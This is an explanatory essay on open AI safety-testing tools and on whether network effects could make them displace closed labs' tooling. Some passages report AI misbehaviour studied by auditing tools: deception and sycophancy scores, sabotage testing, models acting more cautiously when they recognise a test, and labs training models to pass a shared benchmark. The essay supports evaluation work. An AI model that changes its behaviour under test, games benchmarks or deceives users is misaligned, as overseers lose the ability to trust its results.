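The evaluator Apollo Research replaced a private framework with Inspect after a three-month trial. Apollo wrote in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that it expected to lose some control over the design and to spend perhaps weeks moving its old tests. But it also expected Inspect to gain features that would take Apollo months to build. Apollo had found it painful to convert its tests for partners who used other frameworks, and hoped that more groups would settle on Inspect. Inspect therefore has a network effect, because each new user makes tests written for it easier to share.

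The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also uses Inspect. In April 2026, it ran its agent tests of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with Inspect's built-in agent. Other developers have begun to support Inspect's file format, and Transluce explains in *Inspect* how to load Inspect logs into Docent, a separate analysis tool.

There is much less evidence that closed labs use Inspect directly. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* names METR, Apollo and unspecified government institutions as users, but no frontier lab. Labs do contribute tests that run on it. Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 200 ready-made tests, includes some from Google DeepMind, according to *inspect-evals 0.30.0*. Labs also have unpublished internal frameworks, so outsiders can't tell how much of the labs' own testing Inspect has replaced.

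### Automated auditing

A fixed list of questions can miss behaviour that appears only in a long conversation. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one AI model to test another. The Decoder reports that it is built on Inspect. The user briefly describes a scenario and gets back a transcript scored from 1 to 10 for behaviours such as deception and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users.

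Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* gives an example in which an "auditor" model plays a person at the start of a manic episode who wants to empty their savings and drive to Nevada. The auditor asks the tested model for help. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and continue differently, which helps show whether the tested model is consistently careful. A third model, the judge, then reads the transcript, gives the tested model 6 for sycophancy, and cites the messages that justify the score. The judge also assesses the auditor, because a badly played scenario is poor evidence about the tested model.

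Petri has two well-documented users. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reports that UK AISI made Petri a major part of its testing for whether models would sabotage AI research. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic wanted other companies to see the results as neutral, but its announcement didn't say who would pay for the work.

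### Filters and online-safety software

A filter model checks messages to or from an AI system for harmful content. One example is Meta's Llama Guard, first released in December 2023, which labels a conversation "safe" or "unsafe" and, if it is unsafe, adds a code for the type of harm. Meta trained it on a standard list of harms, which users can adapt to some extent.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes two inputs, a policy the user writes and the content to check against it. A gaming forum could write a rule against posts about cheating, and the model would return a decision on each post with its reasoning. If the forum changed its rule, it would only have to edit the policy, whereas a traditional filter would need retraining.

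gpt-oss-safeguard is an open-weight version of the approach behind Safety Reasoner, a tool OpenAI uses for its own products. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) compares them on two public test sets. They did about equally well on one, and Safety Reasoner did slightly better on the other, so by OpenAI's own measurements, users of the open model lose little accuracy.

Running such a filter can take a lot of computing power, though. OpenAI uses small, fast filters to choose what Safety Reasoner checks, but safety reasoning still took up to 16% of total computing in some of the company's launches. Filters trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can also be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard.

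Public evidence about who relies on gpt-oss-safeguard or Llama Guard is weak. Discord and several other organisations tested gpt-oss-safeguard early on, and Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* (2026) describes a child-safety hackathon where engineers tried it. Neither the tests nor the hackathon shows that a company uses it every day. Llama Guard's use is also hard to measure because companies rarely disclose which filter protects a product.

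ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that develops and maintains free safety software for online platforms. Alphabet, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord were among its founding backers, and it had raised more than $27 million by its launch, according to Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025).

ROOST's best-documented tool is Osprey, which monitors activity on a platform rather than an AI model's behaviour. Osprey checks events such as logins and posts against rules written by the platform's staff, and flags any that look suspicious or malicious. Discord wrote the software, donated it to ROOST, and now runs the version that ROOST's community improved. According to ROOST, Osprey processes over 45 million events a day at the social network Bluesky, where the first automated rules led to more than 100,000 enforcement actions daily.

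Discord's *How ROOST is Advancing Online Safety*, by ROOST's board chair, gives a much larger figure of over 360 million users across several platforms. The figure appears to count everyone on a platform that uses a ROOST tool, so it mostly reflects the size of the platforms. François (2025), in *ROOST in Review*, writes that some of the most urgently needed tools, especially for child safety, still have no open version.

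### Interpretability libraries and common benchmarks

An interpretability library helps researchers study what happens inside a model. They supply the model's weights and some text, and the library returns the numbers the model calculates at each step. They can then change some of these numbers to see how the output changes.

Neel Nanda wrote one such library, TransformerLens, after leaving Anthropic, and based its main features on Garcon, a private Anthropic tool. Researchers have used TransformerLens in many published studies of small open-weight models. Outsiders can't use it on a closed model such as Claude, because they don't have the weights. In 2025, Anthropic released an open library for tracing a model's internal steps. It has the same limit, but works on open-weight models such as Google's Gemma.

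In December 2024, the industry consortium MLCommons launched AILuminate, a common benchmark that tests how chatbots respond to prompts about 12 types of harm. Other AI models assess the responses, and each chatbot gets a grade from "Poor" to "Excellent". MLCommons published some practice prompts but keeps about 12,000 secret for the official test. The first results covered models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others, but they don't show whether the grades affected what the companies released.

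The table summarises who is behind each tool and how well its use is documented.

| Tool | Author and funder | Licence | Closed counterpart | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | UK AISI with Meridian Labs; British government | MIT | Labs' internal frameworks | METR, Apollo Research and CAISI |
| Petri | Anthropic, then Meridian Labs; current funders unclear | MIT | Labs' internal auditing tools | Anthropic and UK AISI |
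| Llama Guard | Meta | Meta's own licence, with restrictions | OpenAI's Moderation API | Few named companies |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | Apache 2.0 | Safety Reasoner | Trials only |
| Osprey | Discord, then ROOST; technology companies and other donors | Open source | Platforms' internal systems | Discord and Bluesky |
| TransformerLens | Neel Nanda and later contributors; no single funder | MIT | Garcon | Research papers |
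| AILuminate | MLCommons and its members | Some prompts public, official test secret | Labs' internal tests | Published grades |

### When a closed lab buys an open tool

Promptfoo, a company founded in 2024, makes open-source software for testing AI applications for errors and security faults. Investors valued it at $119 million after a $22 million funding round, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026). Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, reported 130,000 active developers a month and users at more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*. These are the company's own figures, and they may include large companies where only one team uses the software.

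On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement to buy Promptfoo. It promised to keep developing the open-source project and to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was winding down its own hosted testing product, OpenAI Evals, and recommended that customers move to Promptfoo.

The open tool replaced a closed one, but control of the project was set to pass to OpenAI, a closed lab. OpenAI can profit without charging for the tests, because companies that trust their agents are likely to run more agents. IBM funded Linux on the same logic.

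OpenAI's ownership would also create a conflict of interest, because Promptfoo's users may want to compare OpenAI's models with its rivals'. Users could fork the code if OpenAI neglected the project or favoured its own models, but would then have to maintain the fork. Anthropic avoided such a conflict of interest by giving up control of Petri.

### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic had already given away a much more widely used project, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to other software and data that it published in November 2024. MCP isn't a safety tool, but it shows how fast an open standard from a closed lab can spread when the lab's competitors also benefit.

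Suppose five AI applications each need to connect to 20 data sources. Without a common standard, developers must write 100 connectors. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), each application and each data source needs only one connector, for a total of 25. A data source with an MCP connector becomes more useful whenever another application supports the protocol, so MCP has a strong indirect network effect.

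OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, and Google and Microsoft soon followed. In December 2025, Anthropic reported more than 10,000 active public MCP servers, the programs that make data or tools available through the protocol. It also reported 97 million monthly downloads of the main software kits. That figure is far higher than the number of developers because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. Support from direct competitors is stronger evidence of adoption because they built a rival's standard into their own products.

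That month, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded it. The new foundation's board controls the budget and decides which projects to admit, while MCP's maintainers remain in charge of technical decisions. This makes it hard for any one company to use the standard against its competitors.

Anthropic compares Petri's move to Meridian Labs with its donation of MCP, but companies benefit differently from the two projects. A software company that supports MCP can immediately reach customers who use Claude or ChatGPT. A lab that publishes its Petri results helps others compare its models with those of its rivals, and it may gain nothing if the results are bad.

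### What openness does not supply

Anyone can download Inspect or Petri, but only a model's developer can decide who tests the model before release. UK AISI used an early version of Petri to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, and needed Anthropic's cooperation for any work before launch. After release, outsiders can usually pay for ordinary access, but the developer can still run more realistic tests than they can.

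A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it does in normal use, so tests need to be realistic. Dish, an add-on to Petri, can reproduce a model's real working conditions, including the developer's standing instructions and the software around the model. A lab has all of this for its own products, but outsiders may have to guess at parts of it.

Testing agents also takes a lot of computing. CAISI's cybersecurity test has 285 challenges, and CAISI allowed up to a million tokens for each, weighting different kinds of token differently. If a million weighted tokens cost $5, one full run could cost up to $1,425, and ten runs on each of 20 models up to $285,000, even though the framework is free. Evaluators also need secure machines where an agent can run code without damaging anything else. UK AISI has published guidance on building these systems, but users have to provide the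 hardware.

Some tests also have to stay secret. Suppose a model can solve half of the problems in a test on its own, but has memorised the answers to 40% of them from its training data. If the memorised problems are no easier or harder than the rest, it will score 70%. Publishing a test lets others check it for mistakes, but makes inflated scores like this more likely.

CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show how much the choice of tests can matter. DeepSeek's published results put the model level with American models about two months old, while CAISI's tests, some of them private, put it about eight months behind. On a public programming test, DeepSeek's model scored 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, which is private, the scores were 44% and 78%. The two tests involve different programming tasks, so memorisation may not explain the larger gap. But DeepSeek could not have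 trained on PortBench's questions or selected the test because its model did well.

Open tools also need people to maintain them. Arcadia Impact, the non-profit that runs Inspect Evals, said in a 2025 appeal on the funding website Manifund that it had asked UK AISI to increase its funding from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to 3, but budget limits and a tax change left it with 1.2. It expected to have about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer most users promptly.

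Users had found tests that crashed and others that failed without warning, so some were repeating the same checks before they trusted a result. Government institutes in Britain and the United States depended on the collection, yet its maintainers had to ask the public for $50,000 to cover three months, which they received. Two of the donors, Nanda and Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn, argued that a larger funder should take over, and Hobbhahn thought the project deserved hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

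## What tipping models predict for open safety tools

The spread of Inspect among evaluators suggests a hopeful argument, in which open tools win first and closed labs then lose ground. It has three premises:

1. Open safety tools have network effects, so each new user makes them more valuable to others.
2. Once enough organisations use these tools, every lab has to use them too.
3. When every lab uses open tools, closed labs lose ground to an open ecosystem of models and developers.

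Some safety tools have strong network effects. But labs can use shared tools alongside private ones, and a safety tool doesn't replace a model. The weakest step in the argument is the inference that closed labs will decline as shared tools spread.

### Which tools gain from more users

Organisations that save test results in different formats can't easily check or combine each other's work. Each one that adopts a common format gives the others using it more results to compare. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposed such a format and collected results for 22,235 models. Those results came in 31 different formats.

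In an example they give, Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, with one evaluation framework and 48.8 with another. A rival that scored 55 could look better or worse than LLaMA, depending on which figure a buyer saw. A common format can record the software and settings behind each score, though it can't make the two scores agree. This information is often missing. Averaged across the 31 formats, only 27% of results included the name of the service that ran the model, and 23% included the "temperature", a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary.

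Shared audit methods also have a strong network effect. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because the absolute values depend on which scenarios the test includes. A lab's Petri score is therefore of little use to customers until its competitors have scores too.

Libraries of ready-made tests gain less from extra users. More users find more faults and contribute more tests, but a company that needs ten cybersecurity tests gets little from a hundred new ones about medicine. Filter models gain the least, because a gaming forum needs a filter that works well on its own posts, however many other forums use it. Popularity could even make a filter worse, because attackers gain more from getting past a filter that many websites use.

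| Tool | What another user adds | Likely network effect |
|---|---|---|
| Result formats | More results to compare and reuse | Strong |
| Audit methods | Another model or evaluator to compare with | Strong |
| Task libraries | Some new tests and repairs | Moderate |
| Filter models | Little, apart from shared improvements | Weak |

Nobody has measured these effects, so the ranking rests on reasoning about what each user contributes.

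### How many users an open format needs

The tipping formula can illustrate why the strength of the network effect matters. Suppose that organisations' tastes spread from −1 to 1 (t = 1) and that the network effect for result formats has a strength of 2 (g = 2). An open and a closed format are equally good, but the closed format's owner subsidises it by an amount worth 0.25 to each user (d = −0.25). These values are invented. The open format's tipping point is then

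1/2 + 0.25 / (2 × (2 − 1)) = 62.5%

If 65% of organisations use the open format, its share grows to 67.5%, then 72.5%, and eventually 100%. If 60% use it, its share falls to 57.5%, then 52.5%, and eventually zero. Without the subsidy, the tipping point would be 50%.

Now suppose that converters let users of each format read the other's results, which cuts g to 0.5. The market no longer tips, and the open format settles at

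1/2 − 0.25 / (2 × (1 − 0.5)) = 25%

With converters, an open format that starts with 5% of organisations climbs to 15%, then 20%, and approaches 25%. Without them, it would disappear. Converters also stop a large open format from taking over, so one that starts with 80% falls towards the same 25%.

Small changes in g move the tipping point a lot. At g = 1.5, it rises to 75%. At g = 1.25, it reaches 100%, so the open format can't take over if it starts with any smaller share. An analyst who overestimated the network effect by 20 to 40% could predict that the open format will win when it can't.

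Batzner and colleagues have already written converters for Inspect and two other open frameworks, HELM and the LM Evaluation Harness, so users of all three can share results without agreeing on one framework. A closed lab could write another converter for its private logs and publish comparable results without adopting any open testing software. That would help people who want to compare models, but not the open tool.

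### Why labs can use both

Even a tool that every lab uses may not replace the labs' own. Anthropic publishes a system card reporting the tests it runs on each model. A card from 2026 gives the main results of Anthropic's own automated audit, followed by a separate section titled "External comparisons using Petri". *Petri*, an online summary of the tool, describes Petri 2.0 as a smaller public version in the style of the internal audit. A lab could therefore use the shared test for public comparisons and rely on private ones when deciding whether to release a model.

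Labs may still feel pressure to publish shared results. If five of six competing labs report how often their models deceive users, customers may suspect that the sixth is hiding bad results. Each lab that joins makes silence more suspicious, so even a lab with mediocre results may prefer to publish them. But this works only if customers look at the results and care about them. A lab whose customers mainly want cheap programming help could stay out without losing many of them.

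The claim that "every lab has to use it" is therefore too strong for most tools. It could become true of a format for reporting results if regulators or large customers demand it, but labs have no similar reason to all adopt the same filter.

### How better tools could help closed labs

The main objection to the hopeful argument is that safety tools are complements to AI models. A company that can test a model cheaply is more willing to buy one, and it may buy from a closed lab.

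Suppose a bank is considering a closed model and an open-weight model. The table gives invented yearly figures in thousands of dollars.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the bank | 1,000 | 700 |
| Cost of using the model | 500 | 250 |
| Cost of safety testing | 600 | 600 |
| Net benefit | −100 | −150 |
| Cost of safety testing with free tools | 200 | 200 |
| Net benefit with free tools | 300 | 250 |

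Before the free tools appear, the bank buys neither model. Afterwards, it buys the closed one, and the closed lab earns an extra $500,000 a year. The tools make both models more attractive but do not narrow the gap between them.

Closed labs have a reason to pay for open tools, just as IBM had a reason to pay for Linux. Linux displaced Unix because it did the same job, and Inspect can displace a lab's internal testing software for the same reason.

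Free testing also tends to favour already well-known companies. Five companies made 23 of the 24 AI systems that appear most often in Batzner and colleagues' collection, and OpenAI's GPT models were the most common. A buyer who wants a thoroughly tested model will find more evidence about these companies' models than about a new competitor's.

### What outsiders can do with shared tests

Supporters of open tools can reply that shared tests also give outsiders power over labs, because they make it easier to compare suppliers, hold them to a standard and replace them.

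In the bank example, suppose a shared test shows that the open-weight model does the bank's work better than expected and is worth $800,000 a year. Its net benefit rises to $350,000, so the bank chooses it unless the closed lab cuts its price by more than $50,000. If the lab makes that cut, the bank benefits from the test without switching. The bank could also write a minimum score into its contract and leave if a new version of the model scores lower.

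Shared tests can help companies recover the cost of switching sooner. In an earlier example, a company would save $4,200 a month with an open model but would have to spend $50,000 testing and adapting it. If ready-made tests cut that cost to $10,000, the company would recover it in about two and a half months instead of a year.

This is a good reply to the claim that open tools only help closed labs, but it doesn't restore the hopeful argument. The same tests make it just as easy to switch from one closed lab to another, or from an open model to a closed one. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, both closed, had the best overall Petri results, while xAI's Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. A Grok customer who acted on these results would move to another closed lab. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, although it used models from Google and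 OpenAI as well as its own to judge the transcripts.

Customers don't always act on test results either. In 2025, OpenRouter's users kept choosing GPT-4.1 over a cheaper open model that scored higher on two published tests. So shared safety tests are more likely to help customers and regulators in their dealings with labs than to move revenue to open developers.

### Who could get labs to agree

Each lab already has its own testing software, so labs may want a common format but disagree about which one. Farrell and Klemperer suggest that standards organisations can help prevent "splintering", in which adopters choose incompatible options.

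A few large adopters could be enough to start a bandwagon. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House in September 2026. If these six companies were the whole market and counted equally, four of them (67%) would have to adopt a tool to pass the 62.5% tipping point in the example. Rivals have cooperated on testing before, as when Anthropic adapted its auditing agents to compare different companies' models in an exercise with OpenAI.

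The accord's deadlines give these companies an opportunity to agree. By 31 December 2026, each is due to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce technical controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The controls are meant partly to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

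But the accord could also produce six separate systems. The standards are internal to each company, and no published deadline requires a common test or format. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Auditors who worked for several labs would have a reason to prefer a common format. Suppose an auditor needs 200 hours, at $400 an hour, to learn each lab's private format and check that the logs are complete. This would cost $480,000 for six labs, compared with $80,000 if all six used the same format. But if each lab hired a different auditor, each auditor would learn only one format anyway, so a common format would save them nothing.

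Auditors may also hesitate to demand changes from the companies that pay them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two labs could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter qualifications, but the gap is real. For example, an evaluator that helped design a lab's controls could end up judging its own work.

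Insurers have a more direct interest in comparable tests, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. If an insurer offered a $200,000 discount for results in a common format, any client that could produce them for less would do so. Desai reports that the AICPA, the American accountants' association, and AIUC, a start-up that insures AI agents, now offer a joint assessment. It combines an accountant's examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. The assessment covers businesses that sell or use agents, not the release of frontier models, but customers might come to expect similar evidence from the labs.

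Governments could make common reporting compulsory. In September, the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The European Union's AI Act takes a less direct approach and presumes that a company meets a requirement if it follows an officially listed European standard covering that requirement. Companies that use another method must show that it is good enough, so most have a reason to follow the standard.

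The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been writing standards for the EU AI Act, mainly for high-risk uses such as hiring, so their work may affect frontier labs only indirectly. Batzner and colleagues argue that the Act requires reproducible risk assessments but that the tools and reports evaluators use are still too inconsistent to provide them.

American agencies had to buy OSI products but rarely used them, which is a warning for both governments. A rule that required labs to file test results in a common format would have a better chance, because working software already exists, but labs could still comply by filing reports that no customer or official read.

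### The danger of a weak common test

If labs do agree on a test, they may agree on a poor one and keep it for years. Farrell and Klemperer describe "excess early power" in markets with network effects, meaning that early adopters' preferences count for more than later adopters'. A test that labs chose in early 2027 would reflect what people then knew about AI models and what the labs found convenient. Later users, who might know about worse dangers, would have to persuade everyone to change, which can be hard, as the slow move to IPv6 shows.

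A common test also gives labs a strong reason to train their models to pass it. Suppose there are 100 kinds of harmful behaviour and the test covers 60. One lab trains its model on the test until it avoids 59 of the 60, but the model avoids only 20 of the other 40. A second lab trains its model more broadly, and it avoids 54 of the 60 and 36 of the other 40. The first model scores 98% on the test and the second scores 90%, so a buyer who trusted the test would choose the first, even though it avoids only 79 of the 100 behaviours and the second avoids 90.

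Labs can cause this problem without meaning to cheat. According to Anthropic, many capable models behave more cautiously when they recognise a test. A test that every lab uses may become easier to recognise, because descriptions and transcripts of it are more likely to end up in later models' training data.

To make Petri's tests harder to recognise, Anthropic rewrote the scenarios to be more realistic and added a filter that makes the auditor model redo any message that looks implausible. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models showed that they recognised a test. A drop of that size would take a model from 20 such cases in every 100 tests to between 10 and 11.

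The measurement covers only cases in which the model stated in its reasoning that it was being tested. Anthropic expects the changes to reduce silent recognition too but has no concrete evidence of how much. The changes also led several models to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic's researchers found that some had missed the opportunities for bad behaviour, which were now less obvious. A model's score for bad behaviour can therefore fall because the test has become weaker, even if the model is no safer.

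These risks are much greater for a fixed set of questions than for a format. Batzner and colleagues designed their format so that new versions can add fields without changing old records. Labs could agree on how to record results while evaluators kept replacing the scenarios and withheld some from developers. Petri's auditor model also varies its questions between conversations, which makes the answers harder to memorise than those of a fixed list.

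But frequent changes make results harder to compare over time. The third version of Petri lets users adapt the auditor model and the tested model separately. Anthropic made this change so people could use Petri for more purposes, but two evaluators who both report "Petri scores" may now have run quite different tests. Publishing the version and settings with every score would reduce this problem.

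### Predictions that could fail

Economists have had little success predicting the winners of standards contests, so the table instead lists what people should see in the next two years if shared safety tools are tipping. The thresholds are judgements, but anyone can use public documents to check whether they have been met.

| What to check | Expected if shared tools are tipping | Evidence against tipping |
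|---|---|---|
| Shared frameworks in system cards | By the end of 2028, at least four of the six accord companies report results from the same open framework | Only the lab that wrote a tool reports results from it, or each lab uses a different one |
| Results that outsiders reproduce | Independent groups rerun most of these results and get scores within the stated margin of error | Labs leave out the settings that outsiders need, or reruns put the models in a different order |
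| Gap between private and public versions | Improvements to a lab's private tests reach the public version within six months | The public version falls a year or more behind, or misses serious problems that private tests find |
| Funding after a sponsor leaves | In May 2028, two years after Anthropic handed over Petri, several funders support it | Petri has no regular maintenance, or depends on one lab's money |

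Anthropic already includes comparisons made with Petri in its system cards. This is weak evidence of tipping because Anthropic created the tool. Petri results in a system card from Google or OpenAI would be stronger evidence, especially if the results were unfavourable to the company.

Results can be hard to reproduce even with open software. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM tests and compared the scores answer by answer. On a test of factual knowledge, about 92% matched, and they attribute the rest to ordinary randomness in the models' answers. On another test, the official records for one model contained only empty answers, which had scored zero, while the rerun produced real ones. They could not compare answers on a third test because a change in the data software had selected different examples. The common format made it possible to find these differences, but not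 always to explain them.

Money will also limit how much outsiders can check. By a conservative estimate, rerunning everything in Batzner and colleagues' collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, excluding tests of agents, which are much more expensive. If outsiders reproduce few results, the reason may be a lack of money rather than a lack of openness. A useful measure would be the share of attempted reruns that succeed.

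The public and private versions of Anthropic's audit tool have differed from the start. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in autumn 2025, has a separate section on an "Open-source fork" of Anthropic's audit. Some improvements have reached the public quickly. The filter in Petri 2.0 resembles one that Anthropic used internally for Sonnet 4.5 about four months earlier. Now that Meridian Labs maintains Petri, Anthropic has less control over the public version and may have less reason to keep it up to date with its own. Google develops Android in private, which shows that a company can let a public version fall behind without closing it.

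None of these measures would show whether closed labs were losing market share. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar companies that do and don't use shared tests, and see which spend more on open-weight models a year later. If safety tools mainly act as complements, both groups should still spend about the same share of their AI budgets on closed labs, and those that use the tests may spend more on AI overall. If the tests help customers switch suppliers, the companies that use them should change models more often and pay less for similar work.
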